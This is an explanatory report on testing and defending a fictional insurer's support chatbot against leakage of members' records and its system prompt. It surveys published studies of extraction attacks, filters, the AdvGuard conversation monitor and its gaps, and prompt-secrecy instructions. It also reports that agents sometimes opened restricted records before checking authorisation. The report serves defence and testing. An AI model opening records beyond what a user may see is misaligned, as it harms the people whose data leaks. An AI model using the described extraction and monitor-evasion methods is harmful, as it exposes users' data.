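### Ordinary and hostile conversations

OWASP advises testers to confirm that each control works under normal conditions before attacking it. Otherwise they can't tell whether an attack defeated the control or the control never worked. For Larkfield, the first round of tests should be ordinary questions about crowns, bills and appointments. Maya's mistyped claim number belongs in this round because it caused a leak even though she meant no harm.

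The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea built a test for AI agents from ordinary tasks, such as handling a refund request. According to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, they started with a few well-designed tasks and varied the people's data or the company policy that the agent had to follow. Larkfield could do the same with a question about the cost of a visit. In one version the policyholder asks about his own visit, in another he asks about his wife's, and in a third the company's rules let him see the cost but not the treatment.

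In the second round, the tester deliberately tries to obtain protected information. Some attempts should span several messages, because OWASP warns that a chatbot's resistance to one message does not predict its resistance over a session. Others should be placed inside a document, such as a dentist's letter, and uploaded to the application in the normal way. The tester should cover every language that members use and run each case several times.

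IMDA also suggests a test for needless disclosure. The tester adds sensitive details to an invented member's record, asks a general question about that member, and checks whether the chatbot retrieves and mentions those details. This could catch a disclosure like the mention of blood thinners in Maya's letter to her employer.

For every conversation, the tester saves the reply, any visible reasoning, the retrieved passages, the tool calls and the link addresses. She then searches the logs, the saved memory and other members' sessions for the planted details. OWASP adds a check that the search index and its caches stop returning a document after someone deletes or restricts it. IMDA's kit does not cover caches, so a company that followed only that kit could miss documents still being returned from a cache.

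### Reporting by item and severity

Larkfield can fill in the first three columns of its report before the test and the last two afterwards. In this invented example, the tester has run 300 conversations aimed at each item:

| Protected item | Who may receive it | Severity | Conversations with a leak | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted database password | No user of the chatbot | Critical | 0 of 300 | None found |
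| A member's claim notes | That member, and staff who need them | High | 4 of 300 | Lookup tool accepts any claim number |
| $400 threshold | Claims staff | Medium | 21 of 300 | Threshold is in the system prompt |
| Instructions on tone | Anyone, though Larkfield doesn't publish them | Low | 150 of 300 | Model repeats its instructions |

The chatbot revealed its instructions on tone most often, but Larkfield should fix the lookup tool first. OWASP warns against dismissing high-impact outcomes just because they were rare in testing. The password result is reassuring, but it is still consistent with a leak rate of up to about 1 percent.

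The report should give rates rather than a single pass or fail, along with the versions tested and the share of legitimate requests refused. It should also list what the tester did not cover. OWASP treats such gaps as findings, which is sensible because a manager who reads only the table might assume that an untested language or tool had passed.

The test results need as much protection as the data they concern, because they contain the system prompt and show how to obtain a member's notes. Larkfield should restrict access to the results, encrypt them and set a date for deleting the raw transcripts. The tester should not use another company's chatbot to summarise the results.

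An outside researcher who finds a leak should tell Larkfield privately and give it time to fix the fault before publishing. For example, the developer of the travel planner was able to cancel its exposed key after hearing from Yang and colleagues.

### When to test again

Test results describe the application as it was when tested. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after any significant change, including a new model, system prompt, feature or connection to another system. It considers a smaller selection of tests enough for scheduled reviews. Larkfield needs scheduled reviews too, because its provider may update the model even when Larkfield changes nothing.

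Repeating the same questions makes results comparable, but developers may end up fixing the chatbot's answers to those questions and little else. Larkfield should withhold some questions from the developers and add new ones each time, based on members' complaints and newly published attacks. After the developers fix the lookup tool, for example, the tester should repeat the four conversations that leaked claim notes and then try other claims, other members and the email tool. She should also check that Daniel can still see his own record.

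## Which defences reduce measured leakage, and what do they cost?

Keeping private data away from the model and checking permissions in ordinary code reduce leakage most reliably, usually without making the application much slower or less useful. Filters, conversation monitors and protective instructions can also help, but all of them miss some leaks, and several of the stronger ones make a chatbot noticeably less useful.

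Removing data and checking permissions work without having to detect suspicious messages, whereas a filter or an instruction to the model has to work against every wording anyone might try. If Daniel's record never enters the model's input during Maya's session, the model can't repeat it, whether Maya mistypes a digit or an attacker keeps rewording a request.

### Keeping data out of the model's reach

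The simplest defence is to withhold information the chatbot doesn't need. OWASP advises developers to store credentials, user roles and permission structures in systems the model can't access directly, instead of in the system prompt. Larkfield's lookup tool can log in to the claims database with its own password, so the model doesn't have to receive it.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also recommends removing or masking sensitive fields before text reaches the model. This degrades answers more when they depend on those fields.

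*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems and found that some defences made retrieval or answers much worse. In one paper, replacing names and other identifiers caused the search to find up to 35 percent fewer relevant passages. In another, dropping passages based on their distance from the question reduced copying but lowered the answer-quality score from 0.39 to 0.13.

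### Checking permissions in ordinary code

A permission check tests whether the signed-in user owns a record or is allowed to read it. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) built one for a fictional clinic. Their program decides whether to allow access based on the user's role, the patients assigned to that user, and a label on each document. The wording of the user's message can't change the decision because the program never reads it.

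The researchers checked all 2,520 combinations of 24 users and 105 documents, and the program followed the clinic's policy every time. A correctly written program should do this, so the results for the labels are more informative. When language models labelled the documents, the program allowed 9 to 64 combinations that the policy forbids and refused 26 to 100 of the 259 that it permits. Labelling the same documents five times with the same model changed 13 to 124 decisions.

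Larkfield can avoid most of this problem because its claims database already records who each claim belongs to. Larkfield should copy the owner from that database instead of having a model infer it from the note, and should withhold any note without an owner. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 12.5 percent of documents had no permission label. The system let them through, and word-for-word copying of protected text reappeared in 9 to 13 percent of cases.

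The check itself is fast. In Arceo and Narsing's test, it added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to reply. The check stopped every leak between departments, and none of their 90 prompt-injection probes retrieved a forbidden passage while it was on.

A permission check that runs after the search can still leave the user with no useful results. If the software fetches a fixed number of close matches and then discards the forbidden ones, other people's documents can fill the whole list. Arceo and Narsing measured how often a permitted, relevant passage remained among the top five results. One always did with 100 passages in the index, but only 0.2 percent of the time with 50,000. Databases that apply the permission rule during the search avoid this loss. The check also has to run on the company's server, since a user could tamper with one that runs in the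 chat program.

Permission checks can even improve answers. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) labelled each saved fact with the people present when the assistant learned it. The assistant could use the fact later only if everyone in the new conversation had been present or had since received permission. Across 10,000 invented histories, no forbidden fact entered any of 200,000 model inputs. A search without the rule put forbidden facts into 82 percent of model inputs. It also found fewer of the facts users were entitled to, because forbidden facts took up places in the results.

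Conversations with several readers need a stricter rule. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that a system should check every participant's permissions before it gives the model any content. If Maya and her husband shared a Larkfield chat, the chatbot could use her claim note only if he was allowed to see it too.

The main drawback may be that the check refuses some legitimate requests. For example, a parent who can't see a child's claim because nobody recorded their relationship will have to phone Larkfield. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring such refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

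### Filtering queries and replies

Output filters are meant to stop a model from revealing private text from its input. Detectors of personal data miss many facts stated in ordinary words, and filters that look for copied text can also miss paraphrases.

Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. It eliminated copied passages of 20 tokens or more. But a program that asked three questions, basing each follow-up on the earlier replies, still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts from a system using the Qwen3-8B model. It had recovered only 3.3 percent after the first question, so a single-question test would have missed most of the leakage.

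RAG-CT, published in September 2026, checks the search results instead of the reply. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-CT*, start from the observation that an ordinary question tends to match several passages about equally well, while an attempt to extract personal data often matches one record much better than the rest. They combine two measures into a score:

*A* = *α*(1 − *H*) + *βM*

*H* is the entropy of the matches, scaled to be 1 when all matches are equally strong and 0 when only one passage matches. *M* is the gap between the best and second-best match, also scaled from 0 to 1. The developer chooses the weights *α* and *β*, and the system refuses any query that scores above a threshold, normally 0.5.

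The researchers tried four extraction methods on a collection of medical conversations, using 100 prompts for each method. Two methods used fixed requests, and the other two revised their queries as they went. The table gives the share of prompts that obtained at least one item of personal data. The rows with a defence show the range across Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 72B and ChatGPT-4, while the first row covers only a Llama 2 model.

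| Defence | Fixed requests | Revised queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69–75% | 72–93% |
| Rephrase the query | 48–76% | 35–100% |
| Summarise the retrieved text | 40–68% | 55–87% |
| Rule-based filter | 3–37% | 29–55% |
| Shorten the query step by step and check each version | 3–19% | 15–68% |
| RAG-CT | 0% | 3–8% |

RAG-CT clearly did best, although the strongest attack still obtained 50 to 67 distinct passages that the researchers counted as private. The larger problem is that Lyu and colleagues don't report how many ordinary questions RAG-CT refused or how good the remaining answers were.

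Such refusals could be a serious problem for support chatbots like Larkfield's, whose search is meant to find the one right record. Suppose Maya asks about one claim, and her note accounts for 90 percent of the match while two others account for 5 percent each. *H* is then about 0.36. If *M* is 0.8 and both weights are 0.5, the score is 0.72 and the system refuses her request.

### Watching whole conversations

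Some attempts to obtain a system prompt consist of many messages that look harmless one at a time. AdvGuard, described in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (October 2026), judges related messages together. It works in stages:

1. A classifier scores each message and blocks obvious attempts.
2. The software links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough.
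3. A statistical test picks out groups of linked messages with unusually high total similarity.
4. A small neural network examines the pattern of links in those groups. If it detects an attack, AdvGuard refuses further messages in that session.

AdvGuard's designers tested it on five collections of ordinary questions mixed with messages from four published extraction methods. It detected between 91 and 100 percent of the malicious messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4 percent of the others. For one of the methods, the existing filter PromptGuard detected about 35 percent of the messages and LLM Guard about 71 percent. In ordinary multi-turn conversations with malicious messages mixed in, AdvGuard detected all the malicious messages, again with up to 3.4 percent false positives.

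The designers also placed AdvGuard between four models and two attack programs that adapt to replies. The programs reproduced the system prompt exactly in 73 to 95 percent of cases without a defence and in at most 1 percent with AdvGuard. AdvGuard took about 33 milliseconds per message on average.

False positives may be a bigger drawback than the delay. One in ten messages in the mixed streams was malicious, far more than an insurer should expect. If 10 of every 10,000 messages to Larkfield were extraction attempts, a false-positive rate of 3.4 percent would produce about 340 false alarms per 10,000 messages, and some would lock members out of their session. The rate was zero on several of the test collections, so the number of false alarms depends heavily on what members write. The ordinary questions in the tests included school mathematics and film reviews, all in English, so Larkfield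 would have to measure the rate on its own chats.

Judging messages together also doesn't help at first, because AdvGuard's later stages need a group of at least 30 related messages. Until then, AdvGuard relies on its first stage, which detected at least 95 percent of malicious messages in one set of tests but only 69 percent in another. In their 2024 study, Agarwal and colleagues obtained protected text with two messages in most tests, so an attacker might finish long before the 30th message.

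AdvGuard's claimed protection excludes several leakage routes, including instructions hidden in retrieved documents or tool results, side channels such as response times, and multiple accounts acting together. A harmful instruction in a dentist's uploaded letter could therefore bypass AdvGuard.

### Instructions and learned prompts

The easiest defence to add is a sentence telling the model not to reveal its instructions. Yang and colleagues studied 1,200 applications and found such sentences in many of the prompts that leaked. They built a benchmark, LeakBench, to compare this defence with others. It contains 50 system prompts, 200 extraction attempts for each of three models, and about 5,000 ordinary requests.

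The tests covered seven existing defences. Four add text to the system prompt, such as irrelevant words or a fake prompt. PromptKeeper applies a statistical test to each reply and replaces suspected leaks with replies generated from a dummy prompt. Prompt Obfuscation and SysVec replace the readable prompt with learned numbers that have a similar effect on the model.

The researchers then tested their own defence (AREA) and a plain instruction against disclosure. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. An LLM judge gave every score on a scale from 1 to 10. Lower scores are better for leakage, while higher scores are better for quality and for consistency with the undefended application.

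| Defence | Leakage | Reply quality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant words | 6.02 | 7.13 | 6.88 |
| Repeated prefix | 5.63 | 7.42 | 7.03 |
| Fake prompt | 6.20 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
| "Only local lookup" | 7.09 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| Plain instruction | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| Prompt Obfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

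The added text kept the application useful but protected little. PromptKeeper did better on the other two models, with leakage scores of about 2.5, but its quality scores were only 3.99 and 4.45. Yang and colleagues explain that good answers to open-ended requests vary a lot, so PromptKeeper's statistical test flags many harmless replies. Learned prompts protected best, but they reproduce an application's behavior from a limited set of examples and can lose some of its rules.

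AREA keeps the readable prompt and adds a short block of learned numbers after the instruction against disclosure. Training adjusts those numbers to make the model give the instruction more attention, answer extraction attempts with a fixed refusal, and otherwise reply much as before. Training takes about nine minutes per system prompt on one powerful GPU. On the other two models, AREA's leakage scores were 1.57 and 2.06, with quality scores of 6.53 and 6.27.

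The best choice depends on how a company weighs the two kinds of score. AREA scores highest for all three models on the researchers' combined measure, which rewards balance between the two. A company that cared only about secrecy would choose SysVec. Larkfield might not be able to use either, because training the numbers requires access to the model's internals, which a customer renting a model usually lacks. However, in one trial the researchers converted AREA's learned block into ordinary text.

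Tests on newer models also suggest that simple instructions reduce leakage only slightly. *Just Ask* (2026) found that a general request for secrecy lowered the similarity between extracted and real prompts by 6.0 percent on average across GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. A long instruction describing known attacks lowered it by 18.4 percent. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports a much larger effect from an added instruction, but none of the attacks it tested had been adapted to get past a defence.

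Instructions can work better when they describe a procedure. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether company agents check a user's authorisation before opening a record. Current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, sometimes opened restricted records before checking. With an explicit checklist, every model handled 97.2 to 100 percent of the restricted-access tasks correctly. That is a large improvement, but a few lines of code in the lookup tool can enforce the rule, so an insurer has little reason to accept even a small failure rate.

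### How hard did the tests push?

Most published defences are tested under fairly easy conditions. Of the 118 papers that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 108 report that their defence improved protection. Almost every team tested its own defence. Only 11 papers allowed an attacker to adapt over several queries, and 72 gave no measure of statistical uncertainty. The most common test collections contained encyclopedia articles and web pages, which hold few secrets.

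Yang and colleagues went further than most by writing new extraction attempts aimed at AREA's known weak points. AREA's leakage score stayed between 1.00 and 1.34, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 without a defence. They then had a program revise its attempts over 90 rounds, keeping those whose results were closest to the true prompt. The similarity in meaning between the results and the prompt rose to about 0.67. A plain instruction had scored 0.63 to 0.68 in the main test, so AREA lost most of its advantage on this measure. This is a worst case, because a real attacker couldn't compare results with the true prompt. Most of the leaked text was paraphrased rather than copied.

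AdvGuard was tested against existing attack programs that adapted to its refusals but had not been redesigned to avoid its similarity links. The AdvGuard paper argues that varying the messages or spreading them over several accounts would slow an attacker down, but it doesn't measure by how much. RAG-CT was also tested against methods that revise their queries, but none was designed to keep RAG-CT's score low.

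The favourable results for AREA, AdvGuard and RAG-CT all come from the teams that designed them. A second team's test can give very different results, as happened with PromptKeeper. Yang and colleagues measured a similarity in meaning of 0.31 to 0.57 between the text leaked under PromptKeeper and the real prompts. AdvGuard's designers, using other models and attacks, measured only 0.01 to 0.22 for PromptKeeper and did not report how it affected ordinary replies.

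The studies of permission checks also come from the checks' designers and use invented data. But a company can confirm the studies' main result more easily, by calling the lookup tool directly, because the outcome doesn't depend on how inventive an attacker is.

### Larkfield's options

| Layer | Would stop | Would not stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the $400 threshold and any passwords from the prompt | Their disclosure from the prompt | A dentist working out the threshold from payment times | Almost none |
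| Check claim ownership in the search and the lookup tool | Daniel's record reaching Maya | Maya's blood thinners appearing in a letter to her employer | Keeping family and staff permissions up to date |
| Mask personal data in replies | Many names and numbers | Health details in ordinary words | Masked answers for members asking about themselves |
| Monitor conversations with AdvGuard | Many repeated attempts to obtain the prompt | Maya's typing error, or instructions in an uploaded letter | False alarms that end a session |
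| Tell the model to keep its prompt private | Some simple requests | Persistent attempts | Almost none |

Larkfield should start with the defences in the first two rows, which fix the faults that exposed Daniel's record and the threshold. The others make more sense as backup protection for any information the model still has to receive.

Checking that Maya owns her record would not keep her blood thinners out of the letter to her employer. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends separate checks on whose record a user may see, which kinds of data, and which fields. Larkfield could draft the letter in a new model call that receives only the appointment date. The blood thinners could not then appear in the draft, but a member who wanted to mention them would have to add the sentence herself.
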